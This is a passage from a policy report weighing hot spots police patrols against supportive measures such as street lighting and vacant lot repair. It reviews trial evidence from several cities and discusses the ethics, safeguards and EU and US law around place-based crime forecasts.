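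These are small numbers. If the crimes occurred independently, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 6 percent of the time. The researchers' stronger statistical result comes from a model that uses the number of patrols at each hot spot, which officers partly decided for themselves. But officers patrolled the more violent hot spots about as often as the others, so their choices probably did not create the effect.

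Only foot patrols were associated with less violence. Officers chose whether to walk or drive, so this is weaker evidence than the main comparison, but it is a good reason to test foot patrols first.

The patrols prevented 24 serious violent crimes and cost less than $300,000, or at most $12,500 per crime prevented. The researchers valued the prevented crimes at $3.4 million. These crimes were 1.6 percent of the citywide total, so the program was too small to change the city's overall level of violence much.

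Police made four arrests during or within half an hour of more than 24,000 patrols. Two were for minor drug offenses and two followed emergency calls about domestic disturbances. Department policy told officers to talk to residents and avoid zero-tolerance enforcement. The low number of arrests suggests that the patrols worked by deterring people rather than jailing them. It does not prove that residents found the patrols unobtrusive, because the count does not include stops or searches.

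Patrols had less effect in Medellín, Colombia, where police increased patrols for six months at 384 of 967 hot spots. Patrol time rose from about an hour a day to at least 105 minutes, according to *Outcome Modeling in Design-Based Inference for Spatial Settings* (2026), a reanalysis of the trial. *Hot spots policing in a high-crime environment* (Collazos and colleagues, 2021) found fewer car thefts and a short-term improvement in how safe people felt, but no direct effect on other crimes. Organized gangs are powerful in much of Medellín, and a few extra police visits may not deter their members.

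### Bogotá's test of patrols and city services

In January 2016, a new mayor took office in Bogotá after promising to concentrate police and city services on the most dangerous streets. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, worked with the city to test this approach in an eight-month randomized trial on 1,919 street segments. They assigned 681 segments to extra patrols, 126 to extra city services, 75 to both and 1,037 to neither.

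An earlier working paper, *Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019), reports that patrol time rose from 92 to 169 minutes a day on the streets assigned extra patrols. Officers did their usual work there, which included stopping and frisking people they considered suspicious, but they made no more arrests than on other streets.

City services were much less reliable than police patrols. Of the 201 streets on the services list, city agencies decided that 123 needed cleaning and 47 needed better lighting. Crews cleaned 74, improved the lighting on 41 and removed no graffiti, so at most 115 streets received any service. About 14 percent of people surveyed on streets outside the services program had noticed better services, and the share was only 1.6 percentage points higher on the listed streets.

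Santiago Tobón, one of the researchers, told Méndez Beck in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that the agencies providing the services were independent of the city's security office and less accountable for keeping their commitments. Bogotá is therefore a good test of doubling patrol time but a poor test of how much working lights and clean streets can reduce crime.

A later experiment in Medellín also suggests that a supportive program needs a capable city government. The city assigned full-time civilian liaisons to help neighborhoods with disorder and public safety. According to NCJA's *Civilian anti-crime program tested in Colombian experiment*, the liaisons had no effect on crime except where the government already had a strong and trusted presence.

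#### The effect of each measure alone

On streets in Bogotá without extra patrols or services, police recorded an average of only 0.74 crimes in eight months. The estimated reductions in the working paper were 13 percent for extra patrols and 18 percent for city services, but either result could be due to chance. On streets with a lot of crime, the estimated reductions were about 25 percent, but these could also be due to chance.

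Many of these streets were not hot spots in the usual sense. The average street had about five reported crimes in four years, partly because the city let police commanders replace streets on its list with others they considered troublesome. Official records also captured only about a fifth of all crimes. A modest effect would be hard to detect on such streets, though the trial was much larger than most.

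The researchers also looked at almost 78,000 other streets within 250 meters. With these included, their best estimate was that the program increased reported property crimes by 990 and reduced violent crimes by 177. The net increase of about 800 crimes, or 2 percent of the city's total, could also be due to chance. In the published article, they conclude that the program probably did not reduce total crime by more than 2 percent.

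The estimated increase per street is tiny, at roughly one extra crime for every 90 nearby streets, so a smaller study could easily miss it. According to the working paper, the median study of hot spots policing had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group, and many studies looked only one or two blocks away. This weakens the general finding that crime does not move to nearby streets, but doesn't overturn it, because studies with more statistical power have found benefits nearby more often than harm, and Bogotá's own estimate is uncertain.

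The difference between property and violent crime was less likely to be due to chance. A thief who wants a phone can look for one on the next street, but someone about to start a fight may calm down if a patrol interrupts. The mayor's office estimated that 81 percent of Bogotá's homicides in 2015 resulted from fights. If that explanation is right, patrols may prevent more harm outside a bar at closing time than on a street where thieves steal from cars.

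The evidence that the worst violence fell is weak. The working paper's abstract reports a 5 percent citywide fall in homicides and rapes, but its introduction reports a 1 percent fall in homicides and sexual assaults. Neither change was clearly different from zero, and the published article's abstract mentions neither.

#### The 75 streets that received both

The most striking result came from the 75 streets assigned to both patrols and services, where reported crime fell by 45.6 percent and people felt safer, according to CEBCP's account of the published article. IDB's *Hot Spot Policing and Municipal Services Intervention (Bogotá)* gives the same figure. The earlier working paper put the reduction at 57 percent, which J-PAL's *Improving Security through Concentrated Policing in Bogotá, Colombia* still uses.

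The researchers warned against relying on this result. By chance, the 75 streets had more crime than the others before the trial, and the fall is statistically significant only when the analysis adjusts for such differences. At the average rate for untreated streets, 75 streets would have about 56 reported crimes in eight months, so a fall of 45.6 percent would mean about 25 fewer crimes.

The working paper's estimates also imply that patrols alone and services alone had almost no effect on crime, while the two together cut it by about half. This is possible, since a patrol might make people feel safe enough to use a street, and a repaired lamp might help them watch it after the officers leave. But so large a joint effect is harder to believe because many of the 75 streets probably never received a new lamp or a clean-up. The Bogotá results are a good reason to test the combination again,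 but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how well it works.

### Lowell's mixture of repairs and enforcement

The police in Lowell, Massachusetts, had more success with a combination of measures. In *Policing Crime and Disorder Hot Spots*, Braga and Bond (2008) matched 34 hot spots into 17 pairs with similar problems and flipped a coin to choose which one in each pair to treat. The 34 hot spots covered 2.7 percent of the city but accounted for 23.5 percent of its calls about crime and disorder.

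Police captains had a year from September 2005 to improve the 17 treated places. They chose the measures themselves and answered for the results at monthly meetings. On average, each place received 4.4 situational measures, such as clearing a vacant lot, improving the lighting or inspecting a rowdy tavern, and about one social service measure, such as finding housing for a homeless person. Officers also patrolled, dispersed loiterers, frisked people and arrested public drinkers and drug sellers.

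The researchers compared calls in the six months before and after the program. They left out the program year because officers had encouraged residents to call more often. Calls fell by 19.8 percent at the treated places relative to the control places, with a confidence interval of about 5 to 32 percent. Robbery calls fell by 41.8 percent, burglary calls by 35.5 percent and assault calls by 34.2 percent. Observers who did not know which places were in the program also saw less disorder at most of the treated places.

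Total calls in the surrounding two blocks rose by 5.7 percent relative to the areas around the control places. Every type of call rose there, although each increase could be due to chance.

#### Which part of the mixture worked?

Braga and Bond used a mediation analysis to try to estimate how much each part of the program contributed to its effect. They first found that the treated places received 6.8 times as many situational measures as the control places, 2.4 times as many social service measures and 29 percent more misdemeanor arrests.

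Next, they used a regression to estimate how each activity was related to later calls while holding the others constant. One additional situational measure was associated with about 11 percent fewer calls. To estimate the effect that passed through these measures, they multiplied the two results on a logarithmic scale:

$$1.919\times(-0.112)=-0.215,\qquad e^{-0.215}\approx0.81$$

Here 1.919 is the logarithm of 6.8, and −0.112 is the change in the logarithm of calls for each additional measure. The result is a 19 percent reduction in calls, which is almost the program's entire effect. Misdemeanor arrests appeared to contribute less, and social services had no clear effect.

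The size of that estimate is doubtful because the two numbers aren't directly comparable. The first is the logarithm of a ratio, while the second, −0.112, applies to each additional measure. Treated places had an average of 3.7 more situational measures than control places. Multiplying −0.112 by 3.7 gives a reduction of about 34 percent, well above the 19.8 percent reduction from the entire program.

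Even a correct calculation would be weaker evidence than the comparison based on coin flips, which determined only which places entered the program. The captains chose the measures for each place. Suppose one hot spot is a badly run tavern with a dark car park, and another is an apartment building where two families are feuding. The tavern has more to inspect, light and repair, and may also be the easier problem to solve. It would then get more situational measures and show a larger fall in calls, even if some of those measures did nothing.

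The treated places also received too few social service measures for a useful test, at most two each. The "situational" category included code inspections and video surveillance, so it was broader than supportive measures. The trial is good evidence that the mixture reduced calls, but only suggestive evidence that repairs did more than arrests. It provides no evidence that the repairs would have worked as well without police.

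### Whether policing really ranks first

Abt and his coauthors tried to bring this kind of evidence together by comparing 17 systematic reviews. They conclude that most place-based measures reduce crime and that those featuring police generally have larger effects than green space, urban upgrading or situational prevention. They also recommend including police in every place-based strategy. These are some of the averages they report:

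| Measure | Average reduction in crime | Studies behind the average | Randomized trials in the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem-oriented policing | 34% | 34 | 9 |
| Street-level drug enforcement | 22%, drug crime only | 18 | 4 |
| Neighborhood watch | 16% to 26% | 12 | 0 |
| Hot spots policing | 16% | 53 | 32 |
| Street lighting | 14% | 21 | 1 |
| Cameras | 10% | 80 | 4 |
| Community policing | 5%, could be chance | 19 | 1 |

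The crime reductions from hot spots policing and street lighting differ by only two percentage points, too little to say which works better. Neighborhood watch, which relies mainly on residents, did better than hot spots policing in one version of the analysis, though none of the neighborhood watch studies was randomized. Policing's strongest advantage is the quality of its evidence, because researchers have run many more randomized trials of hot spots policing than of lighting.

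Problem-oriented policing has the largest effect in the table, but it often includes repairs that a city might otherwise organize. A program like Lowell's counts as policing even when officers spend part of their time getting vacant lots cleared and street lamps replaced. Its success supports having police solve problems, but doesn't show that patrols prevent more crime than street lighting does.

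The reviews also cover different crimes. Lighting had a clearer effect on property crime than on violence, while studies of vacant land have focused on gun crime. The drug enforcement figure has a further weakness because recorded drug crime depends on where officers look. Calls from the public about drugs fell by only 12 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

The number of crimes prevented also depends on the size of the treated area. A 16 percent reduction on a block with 60 crimes a year prevents about 10, while a 5 percent reduction across a neighborhood with 400 prevents 20. Abt and his coauthors acknowledge that studies of green space usually measure crime over larger areas than studies of hot spots do. They chose not to combine all the reviews into one statistical comparison because the measures, methods and outcomes differed too much.

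Vacant land treatment is especially hard to rank because the review of it reports effects in standard deviations, which do not convert directly into percentages. Abt and his coauthors also count no randomized trials among the review's eight studies, although the Philadelphia land trial appeared four years before the review. The Philadelphia results are a better guide to the effects of land treatment than its place in the ranking.

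The comparison also depends on how long the studies follow a place. Fitzpatrick and colleagues cite evidence that a patrol usually deters crime for only an hour or two after officers leave. A program can reduce crime all year if officers keep returning, but the city must keep paying them. Lamps can work for years with little attention, and mown lots can stay safer as long as somebody maintains them.

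Neither approach is clearly better value for money. Pittsburgh's patrols cost at most $12,500 for each serious violent crime prevented, but these crimes include robberies and assaults without a gun. Philadelphia's land work cost about $15,000 for each shooting prevented, and shootings are usually much more harmful. However, the review of land treatment estimated that savings from reduced gun violence would cover only 8 to 21 percent of the cost, depending on city size. These findings on land work may differ partly because of where the lots are, since the same work prevents fewer shootings on quieter streets.

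### Choosing between them or using both

The main differences look like this:

| | Patrols | Street lighting | Clearing vacant lots | Police problem-solving with repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Same day | Weeks for repairs, months for a large upgrade | Weeks to months | Months |
| **Size of effect** | About 16% at hot spots, including programs that go beyond patrol | About 14%, with large differences between cities | 4.5% fewer gun assaults across all neighborhoods in Philadelphia's trial | About 34% on average, and 20% fewer calls in Lowell |
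| **Duration** | An hour or two after each visit | Three years in New York, about six months in Newark | At least 18 months in the trial, with regular upkeep | At least six months after the program in Lowell |
| **Crimes affected** | Serious violence in Pittsburgh, car theft in Medellín | Mostly property crime in the main review, serious outdoor crime in New York | Gun violence, with no clear effect on robbery | Robbery, assault and burglary in Lowell |
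| **Displacement** | Usually none found, but property crime may have moved in Bogotá | Usually none found, with some exceptions | None found for shootings in Philadelphia | Usually none found, with small and uncertain increases near Lowell's hot spots |
| **Strength of evidence** | Many randomized trials, with mixed results | One randomized trial and many other comparisons | A large randomized trial in Philadelphia, without similar success in New Orleans | Nine randomized trials, but the mixture of measures varies |

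Abt and his coauthors recommend combining several measures because each one usually has a modest effect. They describe the combined benefits as logical but "currently unstudied," although Bogotá had already tested one combination. Better evidence for combining measures comes from problem-oriented policing, including the Lowell trial, and from *Disorder policing to reduce crime*, where programs that changed conditions at hot spots did best. In these programs, police and their partners chose measures to fit a particular problem. In Bogotá, officers mostly did more of their usual work, and many streets listed for services received none.

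The case for combining patrols with repairs is strongest at a chronic hot spot with serious violence, a known physical problem, and an agency able to fix it. If the main problem is theft, the city should be more cautious, because thieves may move to another street. If nobody has found anything to repair, adding a clean-up crew to the patrol may achieve little.

On the invented block, most of the robberies happen beside the overgrown lot between nine and midnight. Officers could make several short visits on foot during those hours, starting tonight, while the city repairs the lamps and clears the lot. Once the work is done, the city could reduce the patrols and check whether the robberies return.

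## Weighing supportive measures against increased police presence

The evidence rarely shows whether patrols or repairs would work better on a particular block, so the choice depends a good deal on their other effects on residents. This favors supportive measures on most flagged blocks, but not always where someone is likely to be shot within days.

### The argument for trying support first

Extra stops and surveillance burden the people in a place, even though a forecast about that place does not show that any of them has done something wrong. The argument is that the city should therefore try a less burdensome measure first if it would protect them just as well.

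On the invented block, 11 robberies happened beside the overgrown lot between nine and midnight last year. Suppose 300 people walk past the lot during those hours each night, or about 110,000 trips a year. If two robbers took part in each robbery, robbers made 22 of those trips, or one in 5,000. So even a correct forecast for the block is almost no evidence about any one person walking there.

The philosopher Duncan Purves develops the second step in *Fairness in Algorithmic Policing*. More contact with police means more chances of a mistaken search, a wrongful arrest or a shooting, even if the crime data are accurate and every officer means well. If the flagged blocks are mostly Black, innocent Black residents carry most of this risk so that the city as a whole can be safer. Purves calls this the Unequal Burdens Argument. Critics of racial profiling similarly argue that profiling would be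 unfair even if the statistics behind it were correct.

A forecast can produce this result without any data on race, because segregation has tied race to place so closely in the United States that most data about places also carry information about race. Rashida Richardson of Northeastern University made this point at the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Key Considerations for Predictive Policing Technologies* (2025).

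For the third step, Purves relies on a principle of least harm, under which police with a legitimate aim should pursue it in the least harmful way available. Purves therefore prefers removing the causes of crime at a hot spot to intensifying patrols, provided the two would deter crime about equally well. Much of the disagreement is about that condition.

### What more policing costs and brings

Some of the best evidence on the harms of increased police presence comes from Operation Impact, a program that sent extra officers to areas of New York with high crime rates, where they made large numbers of street stops. In *Aggressive Policing and the Educational Performance of Minority Youth*, Joscha Legewie and Jeffrey Fagan (2019) compared changes in students' test scores between areas that had just received the extra officers and areas that had not. Black boys' scores fell, and the effect grew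 with age. There was no clear effect on Black girls or Hispanic students.

The evidence on health is weaker. Amanda Geller and colleagues (2014), in *Aggressive Policing and the Mental Health of Young Urban Men*, surveyed 1,261 young men in New York. Those who reported more stops, and more intrusive ones, also reported more symptoms of anxiety and trauma. The stops may have caused the symptoms, but men who were already anxious may also have had more encounters with police or remembered them as worse.

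More police can also save lives. Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues (2022), in *Police Force Size and Civilian Race*, studied 242 American cities over nearly four decades. They estimated that every 10 to 17 additional officers prevented about one homicide a year. Per capita, the reduction was about twice as large for Black residents as for White residents. Larger forces made fewer arrests for serious crimes but more for low-level offenses such as disorderly conduct, and those extra arrests fell disproportionately on Black people.

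By these estimates, a city that hired 100 officers could expect six to ten fewer homicides a year and many more arrests for minor offenses. These are averages, and the benefit was smaller, perhaps absent, in cities with the largest shares of Black residents. The study measured the size of whole police forces, so its results can't be used to estimate how many lives an extra patrol on one flagged block would save.

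Increased police presence can reduce violence without the harm that Operation Impact did to New York's students. That program was built around stops, while the Pittsburgh patrols reduced violence with almost no arrests. A city can reasonably object to Operation Impact and still want an officer to walk past the lot at ten in the evening.

### Whether the benefits make the burdens fair

The burden of police patrols may not be unfair if they mostly protect the people they burden. In 2004, the philosopher Mathias Risse and the economist Richard Zeckhauser argued that the unequal burden of racial profiling is acceptable if the group that bears it gains more than it loses. The philosopher David Boonin added that Black Americans gain most when crime falls because they are more often its victims. Of the 13,455 homicide victims in 2015 whose race the FBI recorded, 52.3 percent were Black, compared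 with about 13 percent of the population. Purves thinks the argument is even stronger for place-based forecasts, since any reduction in crime should be largest where the officers go.

Purves replies that people have some say over what others may do on their behalf, building on a thought experiment by the philosopher Jonathan Parry. A man is sawing through an elevator cable to kill the passenger, and a rescuer could shoot the man. The passenger is committed to nonviolence and refuses the rescue. Parry argues that the rescuer may not then justify the shooting on the grounds that it saves the passenger. If there are five passengers and one accepts the rescue, saving that one is reason enough to shoot.

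The number of people who accept help matters more when the help also endangers bystanders, as policing does. Suppose a patrol would give each of 100 residents a benefit worth 3, for a total of 300, and impose burdens worth 200 on innocent people. If every resident accepts the patrol, the benefits outweigh the burdens. If 40 residents refuse it for good reasons, only the benefit to the other 60 counts, which is worth 180, and the patrol is no longer justified.

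A person might have a good reason to refuse if the police have mistreated their relatives, or if they have a parent's duty to protect a teenage son from a dangerous encounter. An officer's race would not be a good reason.

It is unclear how many people would refuse. Purves cites a 2020 Gallup poll in which 81 percent of Black Americans wanted police to spend the same amount of time or more in their area, and 19 percent wanted less. If 19 of the 100 residents refuse, the remaining benefit is 243 and the patrol is still justified. But only 20 percent wanted police to spend more time, while 61 percent wanted the same amount. If everyone who did not want more time counts as refusing an extra patrol, the remaining benefit falls to 60.

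The poll therefore supports neither the claim that Black Americans reject the police nor the claim that they want more patrols. A national poll also can't show what residents want on a block where somebody was shot last week, so the city has to ask them. At the same workshop, Charlotte Gill of George Mason University described a review of community policing programs, most of which involved residents only passively or indirectly. For example, officers might go door to door asking residents what worried them but give them no part in choosing the response, so their answers don't amount to agreement to a patrol.

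Consent matters less for a street lamp than for increased police presence because a lamp puts few innocent people at risk, but it still matters when the lamp shines into someone's bedroom.

### When waiting is dangerous

A new lamp can't prevent any violence until it is working, even if it would eventually prevent as much as a patrol. Suppose a street has six serious assaults a month, and patrols or new lamps would each prevent a quarter of them. The patrols could start tonight, while the lamps would take two months. Waiting for the lamps instead of sending patrols would mean about three more assaults (6 × 2 × 0.25).

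During those two months, the patrol would protect people better than the lamps, so the principle of least harm does not rule the patrol out. The people who would be assaulted are as innocent as the people officers might wrongly stop. Once the lamps work, the city needs a new reason to keep the patrol, such as evidence that it prevents assaults the lamps do not.

This claim to protection is moral, and American courts often won't enforce it. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the US Supreme Court ruled that a woman could not sue her town under the Constitution's due process clause after police failed to enforce a restraining order and her husband killed their three daughters. A city may face no legal penalty for declining to send officers to a dangerous street, which makes it more important for the city to decide carefully.

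Some supportive measures are fast. A city that keeps a few mobile light towers in storage can park one beside a lot the next day, and a crew can board up an empty house in a day. Outreach workers who already know the people in a feud may reach them sooner than a new patrol could. A city that can do more of this at short notice will need patrols less often as a stopgap.

### Harm from supportive measures

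A repair can exclude people as effectively as an order to leave. In 2012 the London borough of Camden introduced a concrete bench with sloping surfaces that make it hard to sleep or skateboard on. It has no gaps where dealers could hide drugs, and recesses near the ground let people keep their bags behind their legs, away from thieves. A homeless man who used to sleep on the old bench has to leave, even though nobody stops, fines or evicts him.

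Removing a park's toilets or fencing off the dry ground under a bridge can have the same effect. Before approving a design, the city should find out who uses the place now and whether they could still use it afterward. If the design works by driving homeless people away, it is closer to a punitive measure, whatever it is called. Recessed storage for bags would work just as well on a bench that people can lie on.

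Successful repairs can also raise the cost of living nearby. The economist Susan Wachter (2005) estimated that cleaning and greening vacant lots in Philadelphia's New Kensington neighborhood raised the value of adjacent homes by as much as 30 percent. This helps owners who want to sell, but rents may also rise and force tenants to move before they benefit much from a safer street.

Higher house prices do not necessarily mean higher rents, and mowing a few lots in a neighborhood with many empty houses may hardly affect what landlords can charge. The risk of rent increases is greater where demand for housing is already rising. There, the city could attach conditions to its help, for example by paying for repairs to a rented house only if the owner agrees to limit rent increases for several years.

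Publishing the forecast can do damage before any work begins, because homebuyers, insurers and delivery companies can read the map too. Leigh Linden and Jonah Rockoff (2008) found that house prices within about a tenth of a mile fell by around 4 percent after a registered sex offender moved in, a fact that neighbors could look up. Buyers may react less to a map of robbery risk, since they often already know the area's reputation, but the study shows that public information about danger can lower the value of homes whose owners did nothing to cause it.

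Labeling a block as dangerous can also change how officers behave there, as Jeramie Scott of the Electronic Privacy Information Center pointed out in the National Academies' *Community Responses to Predictive Policing* (2025). Officers responding to a gunshot sensor's alert arrive expecting gunfire, though the alert may be wrong. An officer who expects a block to be dangerous may be just as tense when meeting a resident who is looking for lost keys.

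A city that uses crime maps to guide repairs may start to treat ordinary services as a response to crime. People need working street lamps even where crime is low. Suppose 600 lamps are out and crews can fix 100 a week. If the city uses a crime map to set the order, some streets wait one week and others wait six. But if the city pays for only 100 repairs, only the streets ranked highest on the map get working lamps, and residents of a quiet street can get one only after enough of them have become victims. A fairer policy is to maintain a basic standard everywhere and use the crime map to set the order of work and decide where to add extra services.

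Freddy Martinez of Lucy Parsons Labs, a Chicago transparency group, told the workshop that the city's high-crime areas also have lead in the water, poverty and closed schools. "It is always the same map," he said. If so, a city could often choose neighborhoods for investment from health and housing data alone, without making their right to services depend on police records. It would still need crime locations to find which dark corners have robberies.

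### Who should act on a forecast

In *The Rise of Big Data Policing* (2017), Andrew Ferguson, a law professor and former public defender, proposes that cities separate finding a risk from sending police to deal with it. He calls this "bright data." He thinks police may sometimes be necessary, but another response may be better and last longer.

Supportive measures are harder to separate from police presence in practice. Caplan endorses Ferguson's idea in the Gov1 essay, and the essay's first example is Atlantic City, New Jersey. Analysts there linked shootings to drug sales around certain convenience stores, laundromats and vacant buildings. The city prioritized vacant properties and new street lights near these businesses, but police also patrolled around the laundromats and visited store managers every shift. Police usually own the crime data and already have people on duty. Unless another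 agency has the money and staff to respond, a forecast will tend to lead to a patrol.

*Predictive Policing and the Ethics of Preemption* (Susser, 2021) proposes giving predictive tools to social workers and counselors instead of police. A police officer sees a person on a list of likely offenders as a threat to the public, while a social worker sees somebody who may need help. An officer's mistake can deprive an innocent person of dignity or liberty, whereas a social worker's mistake may only waste public money on somebody who was doing fine.

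Susser explicitly excludes place-based prediction, and only part of the proposal applies to it. The meaning of a flag still depends on who receives it, since a lighting engineer given a list of dangerous blocks will check the lamps. But Susser objects to lists of people mainly because they judge individuals by their pasts and deny them the presumption of innocence, and a list of blocks does neither unless someone uses it against a person.

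Susser also relies on the social worker's duty to an individual client. A public works department, like the police, serves the public at large rather than individual clients, and it may put the convenience of shoppers ahead of the needs of a man who sleeps in a doorway. If that department uses the forecast instead of the police, its staff can't arrest anyone, but they still have no particular duty to the people most affected.

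The philosopher Peter Asaro argues for starting from an ethics of care rather than from "models of threat." In a models-of-threat approach, designers try to sort people and places accurately into threats and non-threats, and treat the response as a separate matter. Designers who follow an ethics of care consider the response from the start. They aim to benefit everyone in the data and look for new ways to make crime less likely. A good example is Sara Heller's 2014 trial of a Chicago summer jobs program, in which teenagers from violent neighborhoods who were randomly selected for a job had 43 percent fewer arrests for violent crime over the next 16 months.

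On the invented block, an ethics of care would require the city to consider both the people who drink outside the shop and those who are afraid to walk past them. This approach does not settle what to do when their interests conflict. An intrusive program can also still do harm even if it is meant to care for people. In guidance discussed below, the European Commission describes a police tool that scores children partly on their siblings' and parents' risk levels. The police then register the children, monitor them and refer them to youth "care" services. The Commission considers that tool likely to be illegal.

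Some groups think no redesign of predictive policing will be enough. Shakeer Rahman of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which campaigned against the Los Angeles police department's predictive programs, told the workshop that new technology has tended to expand police resources and power instead of making policing fairer. One of those programs, Operation LASER, combined predictions about places with a database of "chronic offenders." An inspector general found in 2019 that 112 of the 637 people in the database had no points under the department's scoring rules. When a participant asked whether police could use forecasts to connect people with services, Rahman replied that police may not have the training and that people who fear arrest may not accept help from them.

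These are good reasons not to have police deliver the services, and not to buy police software hoping that someone will later use it for repairs. They are weaker reasons to stop a public works department from using a spreadsheet of past robberies. Without one, the department would probably fix lamps in the order that people complain, and residents with time and political connections complain most effectively. La Vigne, the former director of the National Institute of Justice, defended the tools at the workshop as a starting point for work like Newark's. But residents can reasonably want proof, beyond a promise from the agency running such a project, that the police will get nothing new out of it.

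Defenders of patrols answer that cities can make patrols less burdensome. Weisburd and colleagues tested this in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (2022), a randomized trial at 120 hot spots in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some officers received 40 hours of training in treating people respectfully, explaining decisions and listening. They made over 60 percent fewer arrests than officers doing standard hot spots policing, and crime at their hot spots was 14 percent lower. Residents there were less likely to think police harassed people or used unnecessary force, though they did not see the police as significantly more legitimate.

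That is strong evidence that patrols can do less harm without losing their effect. However, only 28 officers took part, under close supervision, and a large department may not do as well. *AI to Advance Criminal Justice Reform* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) notes that recent reports by the federal monitor overseeing the New York police department's stop-and-frisk practices still describe problems with how officers conduct stops. A city that justifies extra patrols by saying they will be respectful should already have records showing that its current patrols are.

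### Keeping a repair map out of enforcement

Police could also use a list of blocks that need lamps to decide where to stop people. Agencies have reused data this way before. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) reports that US Border Patrol, which already had a large store of license plate reader records, now uses AI to search them for "suspicious" driving patterns and flags the cars for officers to pull over.

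Forecasts can also be reused without anyone deciding to do so. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, described to the workshop an officer who has seen several forecasts for the same area and begins to concentrate on it, even on days with no forecast. This could continue after the city deletes the maps, because the officer would still remember them.

A city has several ways to reduce the risk, none of them complete:

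| How reuse could happen | Safeguard | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Police ask for the ranked list of blocks | An ordinance limits the list to repairs and services, and requires a public vote before any other use | A later council can change the ordinance |
| Officers learn which blocks rank highest | Crews get work orders, such as "replace lamp 4471," without risk scores | Officers can see where the crews go |
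| Police add a block's score to a resident's file | The system holds no names or home addresses, and the ordinance bars officers from citing a score as grounds for a stop | Police can match blocks to people in their own records |
| Residents' accounts reach detectives | Staff write down conditions and times, but no names | Police who attend the meeting hear the names anyway |

Police already have the crime reports behind most forecasts, so hiding the repair list can't stop them from making their own map. The safeguards are most useful for protecting information the police do not have, such as an inspector's notes on the inside of a house or a shopkeeper's account of who waits beside the lot. Residents may stop talking to the repair program's staff if what they say leads to a neighbor's arrest. They should know before a meeting starts whether police are in the room.

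Someone also has to check that the rules are followed. The British civil liberties group Liberty has a petition, *Demand Limits on Police AI*, that covers forecasts of where crime will happen. Its demands include a traceable record of how each system reached a decision, a named person accountable for it, and a regulator able to enforce the rules. For a repair map, the city could log everyone who opens the ranked list and have an outside auditor compare the log with later patrols and stops.

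This openness conflicts with avoiding stigma. One compromise is to publish the method, the data sources, the number of repairs in each district and the audit results, but give the block-by-block scores only to the auditor and the repair agencies. Residents could ask for their own block's score and challenge it. Where public records laws would force the city to release the whole list, the city could at least limit how long blocks are labeled high-risk by deleting the scores once the work is done.

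### What the law covers

American law gives people on a flagged block limited protection. An officer needs reasonable suspicion that a particular person is involved in a crime before stopping them. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the Supreme Court held that being in a high-crime area is not enough on its own, but officers may count it along with other facts, such as running away when police appear. A forecast could help establish that an area is high-crime. Joh expects courts to accept predictions as part of the "totality of the circumstances," the flexible standard for judging a stop, so she doubts the Constitution will restrain these tools much. She and others at the workshop called for specific regulation. The headline of Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* (2026) suggests that such regulation has been slow to come.

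The European Union has a more detailed law, but it mostly does not cover place-based forecasts. Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act bans certain predictions that a person will commit a crime. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies only if three conditions are met. Somebody must sell, put into service or use an AI system for this purpose. The system must assess the risk that a person will commit a criminal offense. And it must do so solely by profiling the person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. The ban exists because people should be judged on what they have done rather than on what software predicts they will do.

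A forecast of burglaries on a street does not meet the second condition because it does not assess a person. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* therefore place such forecasts outside the ban in principle, even when police use them to decide where to patrol. The ban can still apply if police use a forecast to judge individuals. If a system raises a man's risk score because he lives on a high-crime street, the Commission treats the score as a prediction about him. The system is then illegal if it relies solely on profiling, with no objective facts linking him to a crime.

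The Act also has a "high-risk" category for systems that are legal but must meet extra requirements, such as technical documentation and human oversight. Examples from the European Commission also put forecasts of neighborhood burglary risk outside the law-enforcement part of this category, as long as nobody links them to identifiable people. The Future of Privacy Forum's claim that a system that escapes the ban will still be high-risk is therefore too broad. The Commission issued its guidelines on the category as a draft in May 2026, and they are not strictly binding, according to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026).

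An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. The new date for several listed areas is 2 December 2027, according to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*. The delay makes little difference to a typical crime map, which would not have to meet those requirements anyway. Another change could be useful to a careful city. Organizations using systems outside the high-risk category may now also process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary, according to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

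EU law therefore regulates these systems mainly according to whether they make predictions about people or places. A map can have the same status under the AI Act whether officials use it to send police to search teenagers or to send electricians to fix lamps, although other laws on policing, discrimination and personal data still apply to the searches. A city that wants to treat these uses differently has to write its own rule.

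### One street under two sets of facts

Suppose a forecast ranks the fictional Mill Street among the most dangerous 1 percent of streets in its city. Two streetlights are out and weeds cover a corner lot. The city can fix both within three weeks, while officers could start extra patrols tonight.

In one version, thieves robbed 14 people of their phones on Mill Street last year, and nobody was seriously hurt. Most residents, when asked, want the lamps and about as much police time as now. At last year's rate, there would be about 0.8 robberies in the next three weeks. If a patrol would prevent a quarter of them, waiting for the repairs without a patrol would mean about 0.2 more robberies. The city could reasonably fix the lamps, clear the lot, park a light tower there in the meantime, and add no patrols. Officers would still answer every call. Somebody who has been robbed there might disagree,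 and the city should reconsider if the robberies continue after the repairs or become more violent.

In the other version, gunmen have shot two people on Mill Street in the past nine days, and friends of one victim have threatened revenge. At a meeting, most residents ask for officers, but several parents are afraid that police will stop their sons. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance of another shooting within three weeks, and a patrol would reduce that chance by a quarter, to 30 percent. The city should send the patrol tonight, because a one-in-ten chance of preventing a shooting justifies the burden of a patrol, even though a one-in-five chance of preventing a phone robbery may not.

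The parents' objection should still affect how the patrol works. Officers would patrol on foot, talk to people, and act on evidence about the feud, but they would not stop anybody just for being on Mill Street. Outreach workers would contact both groups, and the crews would fix the lamps and clear the lot on the same schedule as in the first version. The patrol would end after three weeks unless its commander could show that the threat had continued, using evidence more recent than the original forecast.

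## Measuring whether the response worked

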